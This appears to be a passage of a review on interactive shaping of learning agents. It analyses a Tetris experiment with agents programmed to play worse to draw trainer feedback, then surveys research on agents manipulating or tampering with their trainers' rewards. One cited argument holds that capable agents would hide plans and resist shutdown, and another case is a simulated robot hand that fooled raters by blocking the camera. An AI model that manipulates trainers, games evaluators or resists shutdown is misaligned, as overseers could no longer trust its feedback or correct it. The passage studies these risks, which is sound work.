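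The revised conclusion fits the saying about measurement better than the original bars did, since people shown two numbers may have pursued the one the researchers were not using to judge the agents. It is still tentative, because Li and colleagues turned to the second measure after the first had shown no benefit from notifications, and a search for a measure on which a group does better will sometimes succeed by luck. A new experiment that fixed the scoring system in advance and asked trainers what kind of play they were aiming for would show whether the notifications helped people teach or only kept them busy.

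## Can an agent get more attention by behaving worse?

An agent can affect its trainer through how it plays, as well as through displays such as bar graphs and leaderboards. In the second experiment of *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues programmed a Tetris agent to choose worse placements when its trainer's feedback slowed. They had in mind the saying that the squeaky wheel gets the grease, and the popular belief that a child who misbehaves wants attention. They predicted that trainers would give feedback more often and that the agent would play better because it would have more examples to learn from.

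The agents ended up playing worse. It is uncertain whether their mistakes drew more feedback, although several later papers treat this as established.

### Why the experiment needed three groups

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the TAMER agent. Nineteen people trained a greedy agent, which always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback. Thirty trained a *reactive* agent, which tended to choose worse placements when its own trainer had recently given less feedback. Another thirty trained a *yoked* agent, which followed the same rule but used the feedback record of a paired trainer in the reactive group.

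If the experiment had included only the first two groups, and people with reactive agents had given more feedback, the reason would have been unclear. They might have noticed, perhaps without thinking about it, that the agent got worse whenever they stopped responding. Or they might have pressed more keys simply because the agent made more bad placements to punish, as any clumsy agent would.

The yoked agent separates these explanations because its mistakes do not depend on its own trainer. If Anna trains a reactive agent and Ben trains the yoked agent paired with it, both agents will probably play worse on the next piece when Anna ignores the 50th placement, even if Ben has just pressed a key. Comparing the yoked and greedy groups shows the effect of bad play in general, and comparing the reactive and yoked groups shows whether it matters that the bad play follows the trainer's own silence.

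The researchers use "misbehavior" to mean any placement other than the one the agent predicts will earn the most feedback. Some of these placements are good, because the agent's prediction can be wrong.

### How the agent measured attention

After every placement, the program updates two numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0:

a ← 0.2a + f

b ← 0.2b + 1

Here f is 1 if the trainer gave any feedback and 0 if not. The feedback frequency is a/b. The decay factor of 0.2 means that each placement counts for one-fifth as much as the one after it. This is how the frequency changes for a trainer who responds twice, misses two placements and then responds again:

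| Placement | Feedback given? | a | b | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | No | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

The frequency mostly reflects whether the trainer responded to the newest placement, which always carries at least 80% of the weight. It is therefore at least 0.8 after a response and at most 0.2 after a silence. For example, one placement without a response lowers it from 1 to about 0.19, and one key press brings it back above 0.8.

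The experiment's rule was meant to counter a gradual loss of interest, but it reacts to individual silences. A trainer who says nothing because a placement was good enough triggers the same reaction as one who has stopped watching. The satisfied trainer then sees a worse placement right after one they approved of.

The program ranks all the possible placements by predicted feedback and picks out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the one in the middle and the worst. If a square piece could land in nine places, for example, these might be the placements ranked first, second, third, fifth and ninth. The program then chooses one of the five at random, with probabilities that depend on the frequency. When the frequency is low, the worse placements generally become more likely.

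The trainer cannot stop these mistakes by punishing them. Punishing a bad placement lowers its predicted feedback, which keeps it at the bottom of the ranking, where the rule will select it again. Only more frequent feedback, positive or negative, makes the agent choose better placements.

This is designed influence, because Knox and his co-authors wrote the rule and the agent did not learn it. The agent kept no record of whether its mistakes brought the trainer back, and would have kept making them even if they hadn't. The rule also produces fewer mistakes as feedback becomes more frequent, whereas a behavior that feedback reinforces would become more common. This experiment cannot establish whether an agent could learn such a habit from training.

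### Results for all the trainers

The researchers measured feedback and offline performance over ten intervals of 80 placements. They expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents, followed by the yoked group and then the greedy group.

Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the hypothesis, the greedy agents learned to clear more lines than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024). The reactive and yoked agents' performance did not differ significantly. During the offline tests, every agent chose the placement it predicted to be best, so the worse scores reflect what the agents had learned and do not include the deliberate mistakes.

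The researchers excluded nine people for barely responding: one from the greedy group, three from the reactive group and five from the yoked group. Because the study measured how often people respond, this removed the lowest scores. Most of those came from the groups with misbehaving agents, so the exclusions probably made those groups look more responsive than they were. Even so, the analysis found no significant increase in feedback.

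### Why the misbehaving agents learned less

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations, which they had not yet tested.

One explanation is that the agents received feedback on less useful examples. A greedy agent mostly gets feedback on placements near the top of its ranking, which helps it choose between its best options. An agent that often makes poor placements learns to tell mediocre ones from terrible ones, which doesn't help it much in finding the best. Some of this feedback is also wasted because TAMER learns from errors in its predictions. If the agent already predicts −3 for burying a hole and the trainer responds with −3, the error is zero and the agent's predictions stay the same.

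Feedback on bad placements could even do harm, as feedback on oddly shaped stacks may have done with the uncertainty bar. Fitting the agent's weights more closely to bad placements can make its predictions for good ones less accurate.

The other explanation is that the trainers' judgments got worse. A trainer who has taught an agent to avoid holes may become frustrated when it suddenly makes one, and respond carelessly or too harshly.

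The researchers propose a test to tell whether the placements or the trainers' judgments made the misbehaving groups' agents worse. They could take the placements that received feedback in each group, replace the trainers' responses with scores from one fixed rule, and train new agents on the relabeled data. If the agents trained on the misbehaving groups' placements still did worse, the placements would be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be the trainers' judgments.

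The reactive and yoked agents had similar results, which suggests that the bad placements themselves caused the harm, whether or not they followed a silence. This evidence is weak because failing to find a difference does not show that the groups were the same.

### The analysis of successful trainers

The claim that misbehavior draws more feedback is based on a second, narrower analysis. Knox and colleagues argue that a deliberately bad placement only looks like misbehavior if the agent usually plays well. Early in training, or if the agent never learned much, the placement it predicts to be best may be as bad as any other, so the trainer has no reason to notice a change.

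They therefore repeated the analysis with only the people whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, and ignored the first two intervals, when many agents had not yet reached that level. Few agents performed near this cutoff. In the ninth interval, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line and 47 cleared more than 100, while only two cleared between 5 and 20. When the researchers removed a trainer from the reactive or yoked group, they also removed the person paired with that trainer.

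| Analysis | Greedy | Reactive | Yoked | Feedback frequency | Offline performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trainers | 19 people | 30 people | 30 people | No significant difference | Greedy agents better than both other groups |
| Successful trainers | 16 people | 10 people | 10 people | Higher for reactive than greedy, p < 0.1 | No significant difference |

Among the successful trainers, the reactive group gave the most feedback, followed by the yoked group and then the greedy group, as the researchers had predicted. The difference between the reactive and greedy groups was only marginally significant. A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data's distribution, came close to significance, with the greedy group's upper confidence bound (0.83) just above the reactive group's lower bound (0.82). The researchers expected more participants to soon make the difference clearer.

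The larger problem is that the analysis selected people by how well their agents turned out, which the type of agent affected, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. The analysis kept 16 of the 19 people with greedy agents (84%), but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups. The rule about removing pairs explains only part of this difference. If people with misbehaving agents had also succeeded 84% of the time, independently of their partners, both members of a pair would have succeeded about 71% of the time, leaving about 21 pairs instead of 10.

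Such a filter can create a difference in feedback between groups even if misbehavior doesn't change how often anyone responds. Suppose half the people in every group are keen trainers who respond to 90% of placements, and the rest respond to 70%. A greedy agent is easy to train, so both kinds succeed, and its successful trainers respond to 80% of placements on average. If only keen trainers succeed with a misbehaving agent, its successful trainers respond to 90%. The analysis would show a gap of ten percentage points.

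The results resemble this example. Successful trainers gave more feedback than the full sample in all three groups, and the difference was larger in the two groups with misbehaving agents. The researchers acknowledge that selecting people by performance biases the comparison of performance, so they base their conclusions about learning only on the full sample. They consider the selection justified for studying feedback, but it would bias that comparison too if trainers who give more feedback are also more likely to succeed.

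The successful trainers also gave so much feedback that their agents had few opportunities to misbehave. If people in the reactive group responded to more than 82% of placements, the low-frequency part of the rule applied to fewer than one placement in five. A few lapses might still have kept people attentive.

### Did the experiment show that misbehavior causes attention?

Knox and his co-authors present the results as "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention". They contrast it with classroom studies, which had found that children who misbehave often get more attention from teachers but could not show which caused the other, since attention might also encourage bad behavior. Researchers can make an agent misbehave, but they could not reasonably assign children to do so.

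The results do not support a causal claim, although the design could have. In the randomized comparison, feedback frequency did not differ significantly. The comparison that came close to significance involved groups that were no longer random, and it compared the reactive agent with the greedy one, so it cannot separate the effect of responding to silence from that of playing badly. The yoked group was included to separate these effects, but the researchers report no significance test between the reactive and yoked groups among the successful trainers.

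In a 1974 classroom experiment, Sherman and colleagues tested whether students' behavior affects their teacher. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *An investigation of the influence of student behavior on teacher behavior*, they taught two disruptive students, without their teacher's knowledge, to stay on task and keep quiet. When the students behaved better, the teacher smiled at them more, scolded them less and made more friendly comments. These results show a change in the content of the teacher's attention, not that misbehaving increases the amount.

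Later papers on interactive shaping have nevertheless repeated the stronger claim. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, cite the experiment as showing that forcing a learner to make mistakes can increase feedback. They distinguish it from their own work, which aims to learn from the feedback people naturally give rather than manipulate it. Li and colleagues write in their 2015 article on the Tetris bars, and again in their 2020 article on facial expressions, that an agent can get its trainer to give more feedback by playing worse, but that it then performs less well.

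This summary combines results from two analyses. In the full sample, the agents learned worse, but feedback did not increase significantly. Among successful trainers, feedback may have increased, but the agents did not learn significantly worse. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, cite the paper for a different point, that people tend to give less feedback over time.

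Knox and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with a robot, with other tasks and with people who teach by demonstration. As of October 2026, no replication seems to have been published. The closest later studies drew more feedback by slowing the virtual dog, which gave people more time, and by showing them the uncertainty bar. Neither tested whether deliberate mistakes would work. A replication would need larger groups, a measure of attention that covers more than the last placement or two, and a comparison of reactive and yoked agents that includes all the trainers. It could start every trainer with an agent that already plays well, so that mistakes stand out and there is no need to select people afterward.

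### Neither exploration nor exploitation

Knox and colleagues argue that misbehavior is neither *exploitation* nor *exploration*, the two kinds into which researchers usually divide a learning agent's actions. Exploitation means choosing the action the agent currently estimates to be best, and exploration means trying another action to find out whether it is better.

Suppose a reactive agent predicts +2 for a flat placement and −3 for one that buries a hole, and it chooses the second because the trainer has just been silent. An exploiting agent would choose the flat placement, and an exploring agent might bury the hole to check whether −3 is correct. The reactive agent may also learn something about burying holes, but that is a side effect of a rule its designers hoped would bring more feedback on later placements. The researchers conclude that people who build agents for human teachers should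 stop using "exploration" to mean any non-greedy action.

The argument requires that an agent's behavior can affect its trainer's feedback, which the dog-rating experiment supports better than this one does. It does not require the disputed increase in feedback. It also depends on what the agent's estimates include, which is why the researchers limit it to agents that cannot model the person as part of the value they assign to actions. An agent that could plan to influence its trainer would include the trainer's later feedback in those estimates, so a bad placement could have the highest estimate, and choosing it would be ordinary exploitation.

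Behaving worse to get more feedback could be called exploration in a broad sense, since the agent accepts a worse result now to get more training examples. The distinction still matters in practice, because designers often reduce exploration as an agent becomes more certain about its actions. A rule for keeping a trainer's attention would have to increase the bad behavior late in training, when trainers tend to lose interest.

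The researchers also considered what misbehavior might mean to the trainer. They regard "manipulation" as the least speculative description, since it doesn't assume the trainer understood anything. The mistakes might also work as communication. In earlier work they cite by Nicolescu and Matarić, a robot kept trying an action it had failed at so that a person would see it needed help. The person helped the robot finish the job but did not teach it to do better alone.

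Another possibility is that the agent's mistakes punish the trainer for not paying attention. A trainer who stopped giving feedback would see the agent spoil a neat stack, and would learn to keep responding. This explanation assumes that trainers care how well their agent does, as some participants' comments suggested. The comments are only anecdotal evidence, but if the explanation is right, an agent could train its trainer without learning to influence them.

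### When an agent should leave its trainer alone

Knox and his co-authors warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer to its own advantage should not necessarily do so. Giving more feedback takes effort, so designers should ask whether the extra training is worth it. In this experiment it probably was not, since the agents that misbehaved learned less.

They suggest that a more sophisticated agent could measure its confidence and involve the person only when it is unsure what to do. The reactive agent considered only whether the trainer had responded, so even if it played perfectly, it would have started making mistakes when its satisfied trainer stopped pressing keys, although it had nothing left to learn.

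Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a later system by Amir and colleagues in which the learner and its teacher share this decision. The learner asks for attention when it determines that it needs help in a particular state, and the teacher decides whether to give it. The learners performed well with less of the teacher's attention, but the teacher in those experiments was another program, which cannot get bored or annoyed.

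A request also gives the trainer more accurate information than a deliberate mistake. When the reactive agent buries a hole it has learned to avoid, the trainer may conclude that it has forgotten the lesson and start teaching it again. In the critique experiment, the same researchers had called it ethically questionable to deceive people about their role to get better training from them. Deliberate mistakes raise a similar concern because they can mislead trainers about what the agent knows.

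## When does a learner gain by influencing its trainer?

An agent that planned how to influence its trainer might make the same kind of deliberate mistake as the reactive Tetris agent, but without being programmed to. Whether it would gain depends on how the trainer reacts and how much the agent values later reward. A small model can make both conditions exact.

### A trainer with a changing state

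Let *m* stand for whatever in the trainer's state of mind affects their feedback, such as how attentive they are or what standard they apply. The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the trainer gives feedback *f*, and the trainer's state then changes to *m′*:

f = H(s, a, m)

m′ = G(m, s, a)

The function G describes how the trainer reacts to what they have seen. If G does not depend on the agent's action, the agent has no influence on the trainer. In the data behind *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave real-time feedback on three games, and nearly identical behavior received very different scores at different moments. This is good evidence that feedback depends on more than the agent's behavior, but it does not show that the agents caused the change.

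With the trainer's state included, the value of an action becomes

Q = H(s, a, m) + γV(s′, m′)

The second term, which covers all later reward, combines the action's effect on the task with its effect on the trainer. They can be separated by asking what the future would be worth if the trainer had stayed in state *m*:

Q = H(s, a, m) + γV(s′, m) + γ[V(s′, m′) − V(s′, m)]

The last part is the *influence term*, the extra reward the agent can expect because its action moved the trainer from *m* to *m′*. When it is positive, the agent does better on its objective by changing the trainer. γ multiplies the whole term, so the term is 0 when γ is 0. The feedback such a myopic agent receives still depends on the trainer's state, but earlier events have fixed that state before the agent chooses.

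Suppose a planning agent makes a bad placement to regain a distracted trainer's attention. It receives −1 for the mistake and then +1 for each of the next twenty placements, which would otherwise have received nothing. The mistake increases the agent's discounted return if γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰ is more than 1, which happens once the discount factor γ is slightly above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the sum is about 7.9. The Tetris experiment did not settle whether real trainers react like this.

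### An agent that fails in order to improve

The same calculation works for a trainer's standard. In this example with invented numbers, the agent works either well or badly at each step, and the trainer compares its work with what they saw last. The trainer gives +1 when performance improves, −0.5 when it falls and 0 when it stays the same. Such a trainer is plausible because people rated the same step more highly when it came from a dog that had been worse before.

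| What the trainer saw last | Agent works badly | Agent works well |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work | 0 | +1 |
| Good work | −0.5 | 0 |

A myopic agent behaves as a designer would hope. After bad work, it improves because it prefers a reward of +1 to 0. After good work, it keeps working well because it prefers 0 to −0.5, so it receives +1 once and 0 from then on.

An agent that values future reward may prefer to fall. From good work, one fall followed by one rise is worth −0.5 + γ. An agent that repeats this forever collects

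(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

Steady good work has a return of 0, so the cycle gives the agent a higher return whenever γ is above 0.5. The agent then averages a reward of +0.25 per step, although it does the job properly only half the time.

With γ at 0.9, future rewards are worth about 2.9 to the agent when its trainer has just seen bad work and about 2.1 when the trainer has just seen good work. Falling lowers the trainer's standard, which gains the agent 0.9 × 0.79, or about 0.71, more than the punishment of 0.5. This is planned influence, but the agent doesn't need a concept of a trainer. A Q-learner like Sophie, with a stored value for each action after good and after bad work, could find the cycle by trial and error, and Sophie's discount factor of 0.75 would have been high enough.

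If a fall brings a reward of −1 instead of −0.5, one fall followed by one rise is worth −1 + γ, which is negative for every γ below 1, so the learner never gains from the cycle. More generally, if a rise brings a reward of 1 and a fall brings −*c*, the learner gains only when γ is greater than *c*. Trainers who praise more readily than they punish, as Sophie's did, make it easier for a learner to gain from such a cycle.

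A limit on the total reward would not necessarily help. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that received a reward signal for relieving their needs, with a provable cap on its total reward, but could also refill the signal themselves. Trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents ended their episodes in both tasks with their needs satisfied and the task unsolved. A modest penalty for refilling the signal restored task performance, much as a larger punishment for falling does in the illustration.

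Solving the task would have earned those agents more reward at every setting the researchers checked. Working out which behavior earns the most reward is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will learn. An agent may miss a rewarding cycle, or get stuck exploiting a signal when solving the task would earn more. Whether agents repeated such cycles depended on the task and on the rescaling of advantage estimates during training.

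### Why removing foresight is not enough

Setting γ to 0 removes the influence term, but the model assumes that the trainer's state changes only after they give feedback. If an action affects how the trainer feels before they press the key, the feedback is H(s, a, m′), and even a myopic agent is rewarded for changing them. The Tetris agent that learned to play a tune after each placement would be one example.

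How much an agent can influence its trainer within one action depends on how the designer divides up the task. If the trainer gives a single rating after an entire game, the whole game is effectively one action. Even with γ at 0, the agent could then earn reward by opening badly and finishing well, if the recovery impressed the trainer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

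They also give an example in which foresight would help. A system that recommends videos can earn a click now with a misleading headline, but the user will trust its recommendations less afterward. A myopic system always chooses the misleading headline because it counts the click and ignores the later loss of trust. A system with a longer horizon would count the clicks it loses later and might avoid the headline. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some reasons to influence people, but it also makes the system ignore the later costs of some kinds of influence.

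Repeated selection can also bring back an incentive that a myopic learner would ignore. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes whether an incentive exists from whether the learner responds to it. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to adopt the behavior, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. By this account, setting γ to 0 only hides the incentive to influence later feedback, because the trainer would still give more reward to an agent that did so.

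Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent therefore gains by cooperating when γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the illustration. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, which is the intended behavior in this test. Cooperating would mean that an incentive the designer meant to hide was influencing the agent.

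Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters all the learning rates. Each learner was still trained only on its present reward, but in large populations they often came to cooperate. A learner that happens to cooperate consistently earns 0 per step, while one that consistently defects earns −0.5, so the procedure copies the cooperator without being programmed to look ahead.

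A person can also do this kind of selection by hand. A designer might train twenty agents, keep the few that received the most praise over a whole session, and continue from those. This may favor agents that happened to put their trainers in a generous mood, even if every agent is myopic.

This can also happen without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and no population, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It did not record its previous move, so it could not learn that defecting earns 0.5 more whichever move came before. A TAMER agent, which does not record the trainer's state, could similarly credit an action with approval that came from the trainer's mood.

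People can gain from a steady habit in the same way. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who infers each person's profile from their behavior and chooses an incentive to suit it. A person who poses as someone with another profile gains if the better incentives are worth more than what they lose by acting against their own preferences. In the model, people are assumed not to plan for long-term reward.

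Influence also tends to grow with skill. In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, users became more interested in the topics they were shown and used the service more when it suited them better. Selection made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Because influence was built into the simulation, the result shows only that selection can strengthen influence where it is already possible.

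### Steering what the reward will be

An interactive shaping agent learns what its trainer approves of while acting on what it has learned so far. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what an agent that plans ahead gains by steering this learning. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Banking will bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

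If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", then choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onward, the reward function the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever it does. In symbols, the sum

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

must be the same for every policy π. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, P(h | π) is its probability under that policy, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after that history.

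A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. If the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same answer. If each parent answers at random, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since either parent gives a 50% chance of each career. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

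An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the color whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

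Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on a grid version of the career example, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent asked the mother, even though it could already predict her answer, and then collected the money. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the two careers' rewards, under which going for the money was worth 4.9. Under the doctor's reward, which either parent would have told it to use, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

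The second result is more troubling for interactive shaping. A planning agent could have a similar reason to hide behavior that its trainer would correct. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every riggable process, there is a way to relabel the rewards so that the agent knowingly does worse on every reward function it might learn. They add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and interactive shaping is designed to let people do this.

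However, a riggable process is not enough for rigging. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn and values later reward, and a TAMER agent meets neither condition.

### Tampering with the source of reward

The career example takes the parents' answers as given, but an agent might also change them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *reward tampering* to mean inappropriate influence on the process that produces an agent's reward. That process can include a program that calculates the reward, the information the program receives and a person who corrects the program. *Feedback tampering* is influence on how people train or update the reward, while *input tampering* distorts the information the reward depends on.

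In interactive shaping, an agent would be tampering with feedback if it wore its trainer down until they approved of anything, and a robot would be tampering with the input if it turned its back to hide a dropped cup. The dogs that walked in circles for biscuits were exploiting a flawed reward, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem from tampering.

Everitt and colleagues use the idea of an *instrumental goal*, something an agent brings about as a means of getting reward, to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An event can be an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it would raise the reward the agent receives. They draw each problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with arrows from causes to effects. In the trainer-state model, arrows run from the agent's action to the trainer's state and from there to later feedback, so a planning agent may have a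 reason to influence the trainer. A myopic agent has no such reason, because influencing the trainer affects only later rewards, which it does not count.

Such a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish that one exists. In the example of the agent that fails in order to improve, the arrows are the same whether the penalty for a fall is 0.5 or 1, but the agent gains from the cycle only when the penalty is 0.5.

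Several later papers work out when tampering is the best way to earn reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that an agent that maximizes total reward will tamper if doing so guarantees a larger reward on every future step than any it could earn legitimately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives conditions for rewards that depend on observations instead of the true state of the world, so that an action can improve the observation without improving anything else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a highly capable agent with a long horizon would also have reason to hide its plans and prevent people from switching it off, since discovery or shutdown would end its reward.

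These arguments are valid, but they assume that the agent can find and use an extremely rewarding way to tamper. The last paper describes its takeover scenario as speculative. A human trainer is unlikely to provide unlimited reward, because people tire, become suspicious and leave. In the trainer-state model, a trainer who notices the tampering moves to a state that gives the agent less reward, and an agent with foresight would take that into account.

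### When influence changes the person

A trainer's standard can also change in ways that affect more than the task. Carroll and colleagues generalize the trainer-state model to a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which replaces *m* with θ, the person's cognitive state. θ covers anything that affects the person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

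Carroll and colleagues define an agent as influencing a person if θ develops differently than it would have under an *inaction policy*, in which the agent does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

The main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them, so the system earns −100 for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each one after that. The total reaches zero at the second step and turns positive at the third. A system that maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps.

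A more general theorem covers cases in which an action can permanently change a person's reward function. If the system's long-run average reward after the change is higher than any it could earn without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

Carroll and colleagues list TAMER among the methods that score each step by the person's reward function at that moment, as Bob's system does. But TAMER also fits their separate category of myopic methods, which can exploit only immediate influence. A TAMER-like agent with a higher γ would be in the same position as Bob's system.

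Their framework treats Bob's case differently from that of the trainer who rewards change. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always does. The trainer in the illustration has two states, depending on what they saw last, but rates good work above bad in both. Steady good work is the best policy by either set of ratings, so nobody has to decide which version of the trainer to trust. The cycle yields more reward only because the agent is praised by a trainer whose standard it has just lowered. Carroll and colleagues note that maximizing the sum of the rewards from each moment can lead an agent away from a policy that is best under all of a person's reward functions.

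Real trainers can fall between these cases. For example, a trainer may discover while watching an agent play Tetris that they dislike holes in the stack, so the agent has helped to change their mind. An agent meant to serve the trainer's original preferences must ignore this discovery, while one meant to serve their final preferences may influence them in any way that leaves them satisfied.

### Influence that a trainer would want

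Many kinds of influence on a trainer are useful. A good pupil asks questions, shows where they are stuck and sometimes persuades the teacher to change the lesson. Simon's requests and Sophie's glances were attempts to give agents this kind of influence. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general, using the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions and is meant to change the events it predicts. Carroll and colleagues add tutoring and therapy programs, which are meant to change the people who use them.

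Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that tries to maximize what the user really wants and uses the user's feedback only as evidence of it. Under certain assumptions, including that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal concerning the feedback is to make it more informative. It therefore has a reason to ask about a doubtful case, but no reason to seek praise it does not deserve.

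This design has its own weaknesses. An agent with an incentive to gather information could press the user too hard for it, for example through the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention. The designer must also specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if this specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

Self-interested manipulation can sometimes help the one being manipulated. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader who sets incentives while estimating a follower's characteristics from the follower's behavior. In one case, the leader's estimate was about 46% of the true value. A follower with a tiny budget for manipulation raised the estimate to nearly 48%, which left the leader better off. With a budget about 33 times as large, the leader did worse than with no manipulation,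 and in another version of the problem, even the smallest manipulation harmed the leader. A trainer who underrates a learner might benefit in the same way if the learner exaggerates a little, but the leader in this model is an algorithm with a known bias.

Carroll and colleagues argue that helpful and harmful influence can sometimes be mathematically identical. They keep the numbers and transitions of Bob's case and change only the story, and with some stories the same influence seems desirable. For example, a person who dislikes something at first and values it later might have fallen for a conspiracy theory or learned to enjoy a difficult subject.

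The definitions used in the other accounts leave a similar gap. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the conditions under which the designer expects the reward to match the intended task, so the definition can't be applied until someone specifies those conditions. If a designer assumes that a trainer's standard reflects the agent's best recent work, an agent that deliberately performs badly to lower that standard is tampering, but a beginner that performs badly because it lacks skill is not. Armstrong and colleagues' strongest condition rules out any steering of the reward function, even steering the person would welcome.

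Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user can change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They propose an objective that allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Steady good work in the illustration easily meets this standard, while in Bob's case only doing nothing meets it.

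Their model also cannot directly represent what a person thinks about being influenced. A trainer might welcome a glance that draws attention to a difficult choice but resent a deliberate mistake that does the same, even if both led to identical feedback.

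## Do systems trained on human approval learn to influence the people who judge them?

Theory can show when a learner would gain by influencing the person who rewards it, but experiments are needed to test whether training produces this behavior. In an early example from 2017, human raters approved of grasps that a simulated robot hand only appeared to make.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

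Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended human feedback to tasks that need far more practice than a person could watch. Nobody presses keys while the agent acts. Instead, a person sees two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or reports that they can't tell. A second program, the *reward model*, assigns a reward to each step of behavior so as to explain the person's choices. The agent then trains on these predicted rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

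e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will pick the first clip 73% of the time. If people pick it more often than that, training increases the difference between the totals.

Like TAMER, this method learns to predict human judgment, but its agent also takes predicted future rewards into account, with a discount factor of 0.995 in the simulated robot tasks. Developers later applied the approach to language models, the programs behind chatbots, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

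OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. If the hand happened to move there and raters preferred the clip, the reward model would predict more reward for that position, and the agent would return to it. The agent could learn this without representing the rater or what the rater could see. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

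The post gives no figures for how often raters made the mistake, so this is an anecdote. It does show a limit of continued feedback, which Christiano and colleagues had found valuable in other tasks. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, agents exploited gaps in the reward model. One agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons during training prevented this, because a judge who sees an endless rally can reject it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected the hand, because the raters were mistaken. Unlike Sophie's gaze, which had helped her trainers understand the learner, the hand's position made it harder for raters to judge the task.

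### Chatbots trained on simulated users

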